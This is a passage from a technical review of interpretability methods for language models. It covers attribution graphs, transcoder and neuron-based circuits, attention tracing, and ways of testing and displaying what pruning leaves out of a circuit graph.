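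Models with similar replacement scores can also differ greatly in how much attention is needed to explain their outputs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a copy that had extra training to make its attention sparse. Cross-layer transcoders for both models reached replacement scores above 0.8. Across ten pruned graphs, however, the ordinary GPT-2 needed on average 16.1 times as many pairs of token positions, and 3.4 times as many heads, to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. The sparse copy is much easier to read, but it may not work the way the original does.

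### Explaining the attention pattern

A head's attention score for two positions is the product of a query, which comes from the position doing the reading, and a key, which comes from the position it might read. Both are linear functions of the model's internal state. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each state as a sum of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

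score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the reading position and bⱼ is that of a feature at the other position. Their directions are uᵢ and vⱼ, and W is a matrix that depends only on the head's weights. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Having 50 active features at each position would give 2,500 pairs, so the researchers sort the terms by size and read the top of the list.

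They also have to work out which heads carry each arrow. An arrow that spans several layers can pass through a different head in each, so the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 20 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, three layers allow 21³ = 9,261 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the model's internal state at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. But the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an arrow through an MLP may be accurate only for inputs very close to the prompt in question.

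On the "Sally" prompt, the heads that carry the name attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers selected roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads and reduced the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only in those heads' attention computation. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers suspect they needed so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

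In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option. Weakening these features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer. But when Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question. This is another gap in the explanation, but the scores can count it.

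Their yes-or-no question about bananas is perhaps the best argument for the method. The model answers "Yes" if the prompt says that a banana is yellow and "No" if it says red. Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to one for discordant statements. Both features get strong inputs from the word "banana". The sources of these inputs don't explain which feature comes on, but the heads that carry them differ. A standard graph sums all the heads into one arrow, which hides this difference. Scaling the output of just one of these heads was enough to flip the model's answer.

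An attention head that attends more to one position must attend less to the others. Kamath and colleagues can see which features lowered a score, but they cannot automatically identify which of them mattered.

Another approach is to replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, do this with Lorsa, a set of thousands of small heads that are rarely active and each write in only one direction. They report cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, including induction. The Lorsa heads are the triangular units in the newer graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the viewer also lists the pairs of features that contributed most to where each head attends. On the "Sally" prompt, such a list could supply the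 reason missing from the standard graph.

Replacing attention also adds reconstruction errors, however. Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways of putting trained features into the attention layers, and the errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The replacement score is therefore the first thing to check on a Lorsa graph. It may be lower than for a standard graph of the same prompt only because the standard graph holds the attention patterns fixed.

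Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They propose splitting the query-key interaction space into a few interpretable components.

### Features that stayed silent

An arrow's weight is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. A feature with an activation of zero therefore has no outgoing arrows, and the software leaves it out of the graph. This is usually sensible, because nearly all of the transcoder's millions of features are irrelevant to the prompt, but sometimes the model's answer depends on a feature having been switched off.

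Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for well-known names suppress them. Suppose one of these "can't answer" features gets +10 from the wording of a question and −14 from features for Michael Jordan. Its total is −4, so it stays inactive. This suppression may be why the model answers at all, but the graph shows only the path to "basketball". Both scores could still be 1, and loosening the pruning threshold wouldn't reveal the suppression, because the unpruned graph has no arrow for it either.

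Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person such as Michael Jordan and one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". They examined every feature that was active on at least one prompt of a pair. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but only once they suspect it matters, so the method loses some of its appeal as a way to explore without a hypothesis. A feature that is inactive on both prompts also remains hidden.

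Ameisen and colleagues suggest another possibility, switching off active features to see which inactive ones come on. This could be slow. Their largest transcoder for Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so testing them one at a time on a 20-token prompt would take about 4,700 runs.

Looking at many prompts together doesn't necessarily help either. To find connections that matter across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues weight each connection by how strongly its two features are active together. This removes connections that never have an effect in practice, but it also removes any connection through which one feature reliably suppresses another completely, because those two features are never active together.

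A claim about something the model didn't do is a sign that such an omission may matter. If a paper attributes a made-up answer to "can't answer" features staying inactive, its evidence has to include a similar prompt that activates them. Lindsey and colleagues list the general problem of explaining why a model didn't behave differently as an open question for attribution graphs.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) score a unit by multiplying the difference in its activation between two prompts by the output's sensitivity to that unit. A unit that is silent on the first prompt and active on the second can therefore get a large score. With only one prompt, they use the activation itself instead of the difference, so a silent unit scores zero. They applied the two-prompt version to grammar and not to suppressed features, but it seems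 well suited to finding such features.

### When a different transcoder gives a different story

On the Copenhagen analogy, the per-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven steps, while the cross-layer transcoder put the whole chain in layer 1. A researcher might conclude from the first graph that the model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen over many layers, or from the second that it identifies the city almost immediately. Researchers can't use the scores to tell which conclusion is right.

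Training can favour a transcoder that leaves out a step in the model's computation. Suppose a model computes an intermediate result in layer 1 and uses it in layer 2. A faithful transcoder would have one feature for each step, but a cross-layer transcoder can also use a single feature that reads in layer 1 and writes the outputs of both layers. In the training objective of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty on a feature levels off as its activity grows, so two strongly active features incur nearly twice the penalty of one, even if that one writes to more layers. If both solutions reconstruct the outputs equally well, the single-feature solution, which omits the intermediate step, has the lower loss.

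Georg Lange makes this argument in an online discussion of a post he co-wrote. He says he and his co-authors more or less built a cross-layer transcoder that perfectly reconstructs a two-step circuit using features in one layer. A graph from such a transcoder would have no error influence and a score of 1 on both measures, even though half of the mechanism would be missing. This single case doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in large models.

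The per-layer graph may be wrong too, because its transcoders are also approximations. Even two transcoders of the same type can learn different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for features that reappear when training starts from a different random state. Features with a close match in the other run accounted for 30 per cent of all feature activity in a transcoder with about 32,000 features, and 14 per cent in one with a million. Roughly three-quarters of the matched activity came from features that imitate a single neuron of the original MLP. An unmatched feature may still represent something real that the other transcoder divides differently among its features, but a researcher shouldn't treat the exact set of features in a graph as a fact about the model.

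Transcoders can also break up structure that spans many inputs. Lindsey and colleagues mention evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

These lookup features may partly reflect how such networks have to work. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, even though neither of those pairs sums to 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so the network needs an intermediate one. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this limit also applies to the model's own neurons, so the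 lookup features aren't necessarily an artifact of the transcoder.

A feature in one of the first layers that already represents a result from late in the computation is suspect, especially if its arrow goes straight to the output. The simplest check is to trace the prompt with both types of transcoder. Steps that appear in only one graph remain unconfirmed until an intervention on the original model tests them.

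### What the researcher leaves out on purpose

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their pinned subgraphs, which leave out "boring" but necessary features. These omissions would lower the score of their diagram of 36 + 59 even if its account of the arithmetic were perfect.

The drawback is that omissions that change the conclusion also go unmeasured. When Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that Gemma-2 2B activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, but also has shortcuts that run straight from Dallas to Austin. A figure with only the first path would suggest that the model reasons in two steps, when it combines two-step reasoning with direct association. Scoring the pinned nodes wouldn't fully solve this, since omitting the shortcut could lower the score by the same amount as omitting an equally influential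 "boring" feature.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of prompts and setting aside the features that appear in all of them. On twenty addition problems, the maths-problem features would probably be active on all of them, while features for particular digits would vary between problems. The researcher could then treat the shared features as context and measure how much of the rest the figure explains. The family has to be chosen carefully, because on twenty questions about state capitals this rule would also set aside "say a capital", which is half of the mechanism.

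If a figure shows a single clean path and the researcher doesn't say which nodes they left unpinned, the figure may omit something important. If the full graph is online, a reader can find the most influential unpinned nodes and consider whether mentioning them would change the paper's claim.

### Using the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid the choice of transcoder by building circuits from the MLP neurons themselves, which leaves no reconstruction error. They found that the usual objections to neurons, that they are too numerous and too hard to interpret, depend on where and how one measures them. Using neurons' activations inside the MLP, before its final projection, gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the MLP's outputs. A better attribution method closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

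The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model has to prefer "have" to "has". When they set all but about 200 MLP neurons to their average activity, the model kept almost all of this preference. Preserving just over 80 per cent of it took about 100,000 connections, far more than anyone could read.

For a question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the total output score. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. The groups match those that Anthropic found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder, so the Texas step is less likely to be an artefact of transcoders.

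Several of the other gaps remain. The method still freezes attention and needs a threshold, and a person still chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. For the Dallas question, they scored neurons on a single prompt, so a suppressed neuron would get a score near zero.

Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier comparison only removed neurons with low activation and never ran the full tracing method on them. The results of Shabalin and Piotrowski fall somewhere in between. Using every neuron gives a replacement score of 1, but nobody can read a graph of every neuron, so they compared transcoders with only the most active ones:

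| Measure | Most active neurons compared with transcoders |
|---|---|
| Replacement score with 10 to 100 active units per token | Lower than Gemma Scope, a published set of transcoders, but not lower than transcoders that keep a fixed number of features |
| Agreement with the original model's predictions | Better, after training a linear correction |
| Reconstruction of the MLP's output | Worse |
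| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About the same |
| Interpretability over the full range of activations | Worse |
| Units that respond to a particular two-word phrase, out of 1,500 phrases | Almost none, against 75.6% for transcoders |

The two approaches also overlap. In the last third of the layers, features that imitate a single neuron made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested. In early layers their share was a third or less. Replacing transcoders with neurons would therefore change the early part of a graph most, which is also where Shabalin and Piotrowski think transcoders may have an advantage.

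The main benefit of neurons for someone reading a graph is that a looser threshold can restore anything missing from the MLPs, whereas a transcoder's error nodes stay unreadable at every threshold. But the restored neurons still need labels, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

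## Testing a pruned graph against the model

A graph, whether built from transcoder features or neurons, is a hypothesis until someone changes the original model and checks the result. Researchers usually suppress a feature in the graph and see whether the model's output changes as predicted. A successful experiment can show that the model uses the visible part of the graph, but it is weak evidence about the removed part, because the model can depend on both.

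Researchers can disturb a visible node, keep only the visible part, or disturb only the removed part. Suppose a model prefers "Austin" to its nearest rival by a margin of 5. The visible features contribute +6 to that margin. Pruning has removed two large groups of weak features, group A, which contributes +7, and group B, which contributes −8. If contributions simply add up, the tests give these results:

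| Test | Switched off | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | +5 | "Austin" |
| Disturb the visible part | Visible features | −1 | Changes |
| Keep only the visible part | A and B | +6 | "Austin" |
| Disturb only the removed part | A | −2 | Changes |
| Disturb only the removed part | B | +13 | "Austin" |

A researcher who stopped after the first two tests would correctly conclude that the visible features are necessary and sufficient for the answer, but would miss that group A contributes even more to the margin than those features do.

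### Disturbing a visible node

Ameisen and colleagues validated their graphs mainly by disturbing visible features and measuring the effect on the output. On 20 prompts, they also switched off each feature and measured the relative change in the activity of later features. The Spearman rank correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features was 0.72.

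In the three scatter plots the researchers published, few pairs had low influence but a large effect, which is reassuring because pruning would wrongly hide such pairs. But influence has no sign, so they compared it with the size of each change, not its direction. The correlation therefore doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes promotion from suppression.

They then tested the local replacement model as a whole by disturbing it and the original model in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0.8 means they are about 37 degrees apart. The two figures are consistent, because equally large changes with a cosine of 0.8 give an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. An appendix gives a wider range of cosines, 0.6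 to 0.8, for the largest dictionary.

The match became much worse over later layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, while its size could be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors occur because the local replacement model freezes the steps that normally rescale the model's internal state. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines, so switching to them wouldn't avoid the problem. A claim about two features in neighbouring layers therefore has better support than a claim that an early feature determines the output many layers later.

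#### Effects that the experiment is bound to confirm

Even the good results need a caveat because of how the researchers intervene. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and a change in one layer also affects the next, so adding the change at every layer might count the same effect twice. To avoid this, the researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs once for a chosen range of layers and hold them fixed there.

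When the attention patterns are also frozen, the same fixed weights determine both the direct effect of one feature on another and the arrow between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that the experiment almost has to confirm direct effects. It is guaranteed to do so if the range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input.

Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B is almost certain to drop, so only the responses of C and the output test the graph. Some of the 0.72 correlation may therefore come from pairs with a strong direct arrow.

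In their case studies, the researchers usually perturbed whole supernodes, tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find an effect, but it makes a graph easier to confirm. They mostly checked whether other features and outputs moved in the expected direction, which is a weaker test than predicting how far they would move.

Experiments on the sum 36 + 59 support the claim that certain features help Claude 3.5 Haiku determine the last digit, but they don't support a simple rule for what happens without those features. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. This is consistent with the model using the remaining digit twice, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Under the same rule, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

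#### Pushing a feature past zero

Ameisen and colleagues often found that switching a feature off wasn't enough to change the output meaningfully, so they had to push it to a negative multiple of its original activity. In the DAG example, setting the "say _A" supernode to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect, while −5 had a clear one. They attribute this partly to the supernode containing a single feature and acting on the output through "say DA_". More generally, they suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

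How far a researcher has to push a feature to change the model's answer gives a rough idea of how much else supports that answer. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the answer's margin and everything else contributes 3. Switching the feature off leaves a margin of 3, so the answer stays the same. The researcher has to multiply the feature's activity by −1.5 to bring the margin to zero. If everything else contributed 10, the factor would be −5. The remaining support may come from other visible features, pruned features or error nodes.

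This calculation assumes that effects stay proportional to the size of the intervention, which becomes less plausible as the intervention gets stronger. These features are never negative in normal operation, so multiplying them by −5 puts the model in a state it wouldn't reach on its own. A paper should report the effect of setting the features to zero alongside the factor that finally changed the answer.

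The rest of the model can also compensate for a missing part. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured this without a transcoder, in a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. He ranked 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, by how much they directly raised or lowered the predicted token's score. When he removed the top 4, 16 or 64, the token's score fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of their contributions. Changes in the remaining components offset about half of the expected drop.

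Oskin also gives a reason to measure the margin over the nearest rival instead of the raw score. Removing components shrinks the model's final internal state, and the model then rescales it, which inflates every token's score together. The margin cancels any shift that all tokens share. The choice made little difference in his main model, but in some others the two measures gave opposite results up to 45 per cent of the time on whether a removal had helped or harmed the prediction.

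### Keeping only the visible part

In a keep-only test, the researcher replaces everything outside the graph with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, then checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Running the replacement model is an easier version of this test, since it keeps every transcoder feature and leaves out only the error terms. Even so, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's only about half the time.

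To test a pruned graph, a researcher has to leave out the recorded errors as well as the pruned features. Otherwise, the researcher would attribute some of the errors' effects to the visible features.

#### A larger graph can do worse

Oskin ran removal and keep-only tests on the same graphs at several thresholds. Each graph starts with the components that directly account for 90 per cent of a token's score. He then adds the earlier components that supply a set share of the input to each MLP neuron in the graph, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. Raising the share gives a larger graph. The results for Llama-3.2 1B were:

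| Share of input covered | Components in the graph | Answer changes without the graph | Answer survives with only the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 154 | 100% | 12% |
| 30% | 282 | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 588 | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 1,724 | 100% | 38% |

Every graph passes the removal test, so it can't help anyone choose among these thresholds. The keep-only test does distinguish them, but the graph with 588 components unexpectedly does worse than the one with 154. On three of the four models tested, keeping more of the graph sometimes preserved fewer answers.

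Oskin blames the keep-only test. Removing 154 components leaves over 99.9 per cent of the model running normally, but keeping only those 154 replaces everything else, so they receive inputs unlike any the model produces in ordinary use. The model's distance from its normal state depends on which components the researcher keeps, whether or not they form the real circuit.

Cancellation could produce the same pattern. In the toy example, the visible features alone give "Austin" a margin of +6. Adding group B lowers it to −2, which changes the answer, and adding group A as well raises it to +5, which restores "Austin". Every component behaves normally throughout. A set that really produced a prediction can therefore do worse when enlarged if the added components oppose the answer, contrary to Oskin's argument.

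The direct score in Oskin's main model was much less sensitive to the threshold. A median of 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of the score. Across five models, lowering the threshold to 80 per cent reduced the count by about a fifth to a quarter, and raising it to 99 per cent increased the count by about the same proportion. But this stability depends on letting positive and negative contributions cancel. When Oskin used absolute values, the count at 90 per cent rose from 53 to 23,971. Circuit viewers also use absolute values, so his result doesn't show that their graphs are equally stable.

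#### More than one set can pass

Searching directly for small sets of components gave much better keep-only results. Oskin zeroed every component outside the set at the position making the prediction and let the rest of the sequence run normally. A median of eight components was enough to reproduce the predicted token, while eight random components never reproduced it. The search verified a set for 115 of the 150 predictions he sampled.

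On 12 per cent of the predictions, the model gave the same token with no components kept at that position, so he excluded those predictions. Without this baseline, any set of components would have seemed sufficient on those prompts. He also repeated a related search with a less drastic replacement, a fixed linear estimate of what each layer normally adds. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when he used zeros, so the small sizes don't depend on zeroing alone.

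But the sets weren't unique. When the search started from random components, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size. Their average overlap with the original sets was 0.31, and about a fifth of the pairs shared no components. So two researchers could publish entirely different circuits for the same answer, and both circuits would pass the test. Passing the keep-only test shows that a set can produce the answer, but not that the model normally relies on that set alone.

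The number of prompts also matters. On 28 predictions, Oskin found that his traced graphs preserved the answer 54 per cent of the time, while equally large sets of the highest-scoring components did so 32 per cent of the time. On 150 predictions, the order reversed: the graphs preserved the answer 60 per cent of the time and the simpler sets 65 per cent. With 28 predictions, the margin of error was about 19 percentage points either way.

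#### Choosing the loss before the circuit

A researcher who prunes at a fixed influence threshold doesn't know in advance how well the remaining circuit will perform. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) choose the performance first. They train small models in which most weights are zero, then search for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss on a simple task. Loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. They hold nodes outside the circuit at their average activity.

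Researchers can measure the effect of omitting part of a model by comparing the circuit's loss with the full model's. If the full model has a loss of 0.05 on a task and the circuit has a loss of 0.15, the omission raises the loss by 0.10. Researchers can also compare the sizes of two circuits at the same loss, which is fairer than comparing them at the same influence threshold.

The difference in loss is still a net effect. In the toy example, removing both hidden groups raises the margin from 5 to 6, so a performance-based target would let the researcher discard both. The researcher has to disturb the groups separately to find out that the model depends on group A.

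### Disturbing only the removed part

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda, 2024) includes an early version of this test. Attribution patching gives quick estimates of each node's effect, but it can overlook an important node. To check for this, Kramár et al. intervened on random subsets of the nodes that the method had ranked low. If none of the subsets has much effect, the method is unlikely to have missed a node with a large effect.

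Random subsets are efficient at finding a single important node. If each subset contains half of the discarded nodes, the chance that ten independent subsets all miss a particular node is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Random subsets are less reliable when several nodes matter only in combination. If an effect appears only when five particular nodes are all switched off, each subset has a 1 in 32 chance of including all five, so ten subsets miss the effect 73 per cent of the time.

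Switching off a random half of the discarded features is also a poor way to separate large groups that cancel. If groups A and B each contain many weak features, the random half will include about half of each group. Switching it off removes contributions of about +3.5 and −4, so the margin rises only from 5 to 5.5. The test gives almost no sign that removing group A alone would change the answer.

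#### Searching for the worst combination

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for harmful combinations instead of relying on chance to find them. They study a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method splits the weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents, about 10,000 of which are in use. It assigns each subcomponent a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 at each position in the text.

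To test these values, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number m, where

g ≤ m ≤ 1.

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. If the subcomponents with an importance of 0 really are unimportant, no combination of their strengths should change the output much.

An ordinary keep-only test uses a single combination, with m = g for every subcomponent. The adversarial test starts from some combination and repeatedly adjusts the strengths in the direction that most harms the prediction. In the toy example, it would switch off A and leave B at full strength.

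Bushnaq and colleagues used this test to prune graphs for particular predictions. For the prompt "The princess lost", they looked for the lowest importances that still made the model predict "her". In one version, the prediction also had to withstand random and adversarial choices of strength. In the other, it only had to pass the keep-only test. They then tested both graphs in all three ways:

| Graph | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", keep-only | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
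|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned with adversarial test | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Pruned with keep-only test | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The original model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The six-subcomponent graph looks like an excellent explanation. It has two short paths. One passes the princess's gender to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes a pronoun. The same six subcomponents also produce "her" for "The lady lost".

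The visible paths are probably real, because they match the two strongest paths in the larger graph almost exactly. But Bushnaq and colleagues judge the small graph mechanistically unfaithful because the prediction depends on many subcomponents that the graph treats as unimportant. The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they don't suppress other paths in the model that lead to different words. A keep-only test switches those paths off, so the six subcomponents don't need to suppress them.

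This also explains how a small graph can score higher than the model it came from. Its probability of 0.895, compared with the model's 0.586, could equally come from a good selection of components or from pruning those that lowered the probability. The larger graph has the same problem under the keep-only test, where its probability reaches 1.000.

Testing with random strengths alone didn't solve this. A graph the researchers pruned that way had 14 subcomponents, and its adversarial probability was again below 0.0005.

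#### An attention layer that appears unnecessary

The researchers' other case study uses the prompt "< u , v", after which the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with probability 0.547. Adversarial pruning kept 158 subcomponents, while keep-only pruning kept 14. Most of the 158 seem to specialise in closing brackets or other delimiters.

The first graph includes subcomponents for the output of one attention layer at "v". Removing them from the original model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed them from the graph and repeated the tests. With adversarial strengths, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result. In the keep-only test, it stayed at about 1.000.

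A researcher who relied on the keep-only test would conclude that this layer's output was unnecessary, even though the original model's prediction collapses without it. The error could also spread to later experiments, because each round of pruning would start from a graph in which the layer seemed unnecessary.

#### How hard to search

The adversarial test has no natural stopping point. The pruning search used only four adjustment steps for each adversarial test, which is fairly weak, yet the probability still fell from 0.586 in the original model to 0.443 in the graph of 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this graph still misses some of the relevant computation.

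A longer search does more damage. In a test of the whole decomposition on ordinary text, the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. This could mean that the decomposition treats important subcomponents as unimportant. But a strong enough search can also combine tiny accidental effects, in parts of the model that play almost no role, into a disturbance that nobody would make in practice.

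Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfactory rule for how much robustness to require. They suggest considering which changes a researcher might realistically make to the model, and on what data. For someone who wants to explain a model's answer, switching off a recognisable group of pruned features is a reasonable test. If the graph fails only on a combination of features found after hundreds of adjustments, that is weaker evidence that the graph is wrong.

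Oskin gives another reason not to assume that every opposing effect is an important mechanism. He looked for circuits dedicated to suppressing a rival answer and found none. The components that lowered a losing token's score had much the same effect on other tokens. A model can still rely on opposing effects that aren't specific to one rival, so his experiments are consistent with those of Bushnaq and colleagues. But his findings make it harder to assign each hidden negative effect its own role in the explanation.

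Bushnaq and colleagues believe that keep-only pruning causes similar problems in much of the literature on circuits, but their evidence comes from a few prompts in a small model. Circuit viewers rank nodes by absolute influence instead of searching for the smallest set that produces the answer, so they have no particular tendency to discard nodes that oppose that answer. Their graphs may therefore be less misleading than the six-subcomponent graph, but researchers can find out only by perturbing the nodes the viewer removed.

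### A minimal test plan

A researcher with a pruned graph and access to the original model can run a basic version of all three tests:

1. Before intervening, choose a visible group of features and predict its effect on a node at least two arrows away and on the margin between the answer and its nearest rival.
2. Switch the group off in the original model, and compare the result with switching off the same number of random active features. If the answer survives, push the group below zero and report the factor at which it changes.
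3. Keep only the visible features, without the recorded errors. Repeat the test with no features kept and with an equally large random set. Use two kinds of replacement value, and note whether the answer becomes more probable than in the original model.
4. Leave the visible features at their original activity and disturb the rest. Switch off all the pruned features together, then at least ten random halves, then the groups that promote and oppose the answer separately.
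5. Do the same for the errors. At each layer and position with a large error node, replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
6. Repeat the tests on similar prompts and report how many passed, with a margin of error.

Steps 4 and 5 hold the visible features fixed, so they measure only the hidden part's effects that don't pass through those features. The researcher should then repeat the disturbance with the visible features free to change, because a hidden feature may act mainly by activating a visible one. One run should also let the attention patterns change, since a pruned feature may affect where the model attends.

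If there isn't time for the whole plan, the most useful addition to the usual experiments is to separate the promoting and opposing groups in step 4. This takes only a few model runs per prompt, and it can reveal a dependence that switching off the whole removed part at once would miss because the two groups' effects cancel out.

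## Showing pruned influence and unexplained residual

Most people who see a circuit graph can't test the model. They have only a figure in a paper or a page in a browser, so what they learn about the hidden part depends on what the graph's creator chose to display.

### Whether to show it at all

Displaying what pruning removed seems to defeat the purpose of a viewer, which is to make a graph small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs take considerable time and effort to understand even after pruning. On Neuronpedia, Lin expects longer prompts to bring hundreds or even thousands of tokens and nodes, and says the resulting clutter will need several solutions.

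Mazur and colleagues, who trace circuits in image generators, built about 150 graphs while exploring and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each. After pruning, the 86 graphs they used for validation had a median of 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features. If the exploratory graphs were about as large, the researchers did not inspect most of the nodes in each pruned graph.

Extra nodes may also add little. When Mazur and colleagues tripled the computing budget for 30 graphs, the average number of nodes left after pruning roughly doubled, from 317 to 652. The rank correlation between the graphs' predicted effects and those in the original model rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

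Another argument for hiding error nodes is that they take up researchers' attention without helping them decide what to test, since the nodes have no labels. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes in their graphs, and a researcher with time for only a few experiments may learn more from a readable feature.

These are good reasons not to draw every hidden node, but much weaker reasons to hide how much influence those nodes have, because a number takes up almost no space.

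The main argument for showing how much influence was pruned or left unexplained is that readers can take an empty space to mean nothing is there. At a node threshold of 0.8, the toy graph from earlier sections gives no sign that 37 per cent of the influence on the output, L, came through error nodes or a pruned feature. For a similar reason, Mazur and colleagues never prune error nodes. If they dropped these nodes silently, they couldn't tell a loss caused by pruning from structure that was missing in the first place.

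Showing the error can also direct a reader's attention to what needs testing. Without "80 per cent error" beside "Texas" in the invented Dallas graph, a reader would have little reason to test that feature's source next rather than run any other experiment.

A single total for the whole graph would hide that weak step, because the rest of the invented graph is well explained, so readers also need the amounts for individual nodes.

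So the better default is to always show how much is hidden, and to show the hidden nodes only on request. Ameisen and colleagues' interface already shows feature details only as the researcher needs them.

### What current viewers keep

Current viewers aren't designed to hide error nodes. Neuronpedia's file format has a node type for them, and in Ameisen and colleagues' published graph of a scrambled malware request, they fill almost every position above the scrambled words. But the main pane can show only the error nodes that survived pruning, and the pinned subgraph shows only the nodes the researcher picked.

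The link that Hanna and colleagues share for their Dallas graph is a useful example. Judging by their identifiers, its 26 pinned nodes are 22 features, three prompt tokens and one output, with no error node among them. The table compares what a reader can find in the viewer, in that link and in a picture of the pinned subgraph:

| Information | In the viewer | In the Dallas link | In a picture of the pinned subgraph |
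|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned nodes, groups and labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Error nodes that survived pruning | In the main pane | Only if pinned | Only if pinned |
| Nodes removed before the software wrote the file | No | No | No |
| Node threshold | Through the filter control | 0.6 | No |
| Edge threshold | Possibly, if the creator recorded it | No | No |
| Replacement and completeness scores | On Neuronpedia | No | No |

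Hanna and colleagues write that the link contains all the information about the circuit. It does contain the full circuit as the researcher annotated it, but it doesn't show how much that circuit leaves out. The link also identifies the stored graph, so a determined visitor can look there for the other settings.

Even a recorded threshold can be ambiguous, because Neuronpedia's format has two optional fields for it. One records the threshold the creator used to prune the graph, and the other sets where the viewer's filter starts. If a creator prunes a graph at 0.9 and sets the filter to start at 0.6, a visitor can loosen the filter to 0.9 but no further. A paper that reports a node threshold should specify which of the two it is.

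The circuit-tracer command that Hanna and colleagues document can save files for the viewer, the raw, unpruned graph, or both. A researcher who saves only the viewer files has to trace the prompt again to recover the removed nodes.

Neuronpedia lets users experiment with a feature that isn't in the graph. Lin demonstrates this by adding a California feature to the Dallas graph. This is useful for testing an idea about a hidden feature, but users have to know what to search for, so it doesn't help them find out which features pruning removed.

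Researchers can already publish the missing amounts with existing viewers. Neuronpedia's format has no standard field for either score, but creators can include both in the free-text description or add them as custom entries in the generation and pruning settings. The site may not display this information, so the figures should also appear in the paper.

### An account of what pruning lost

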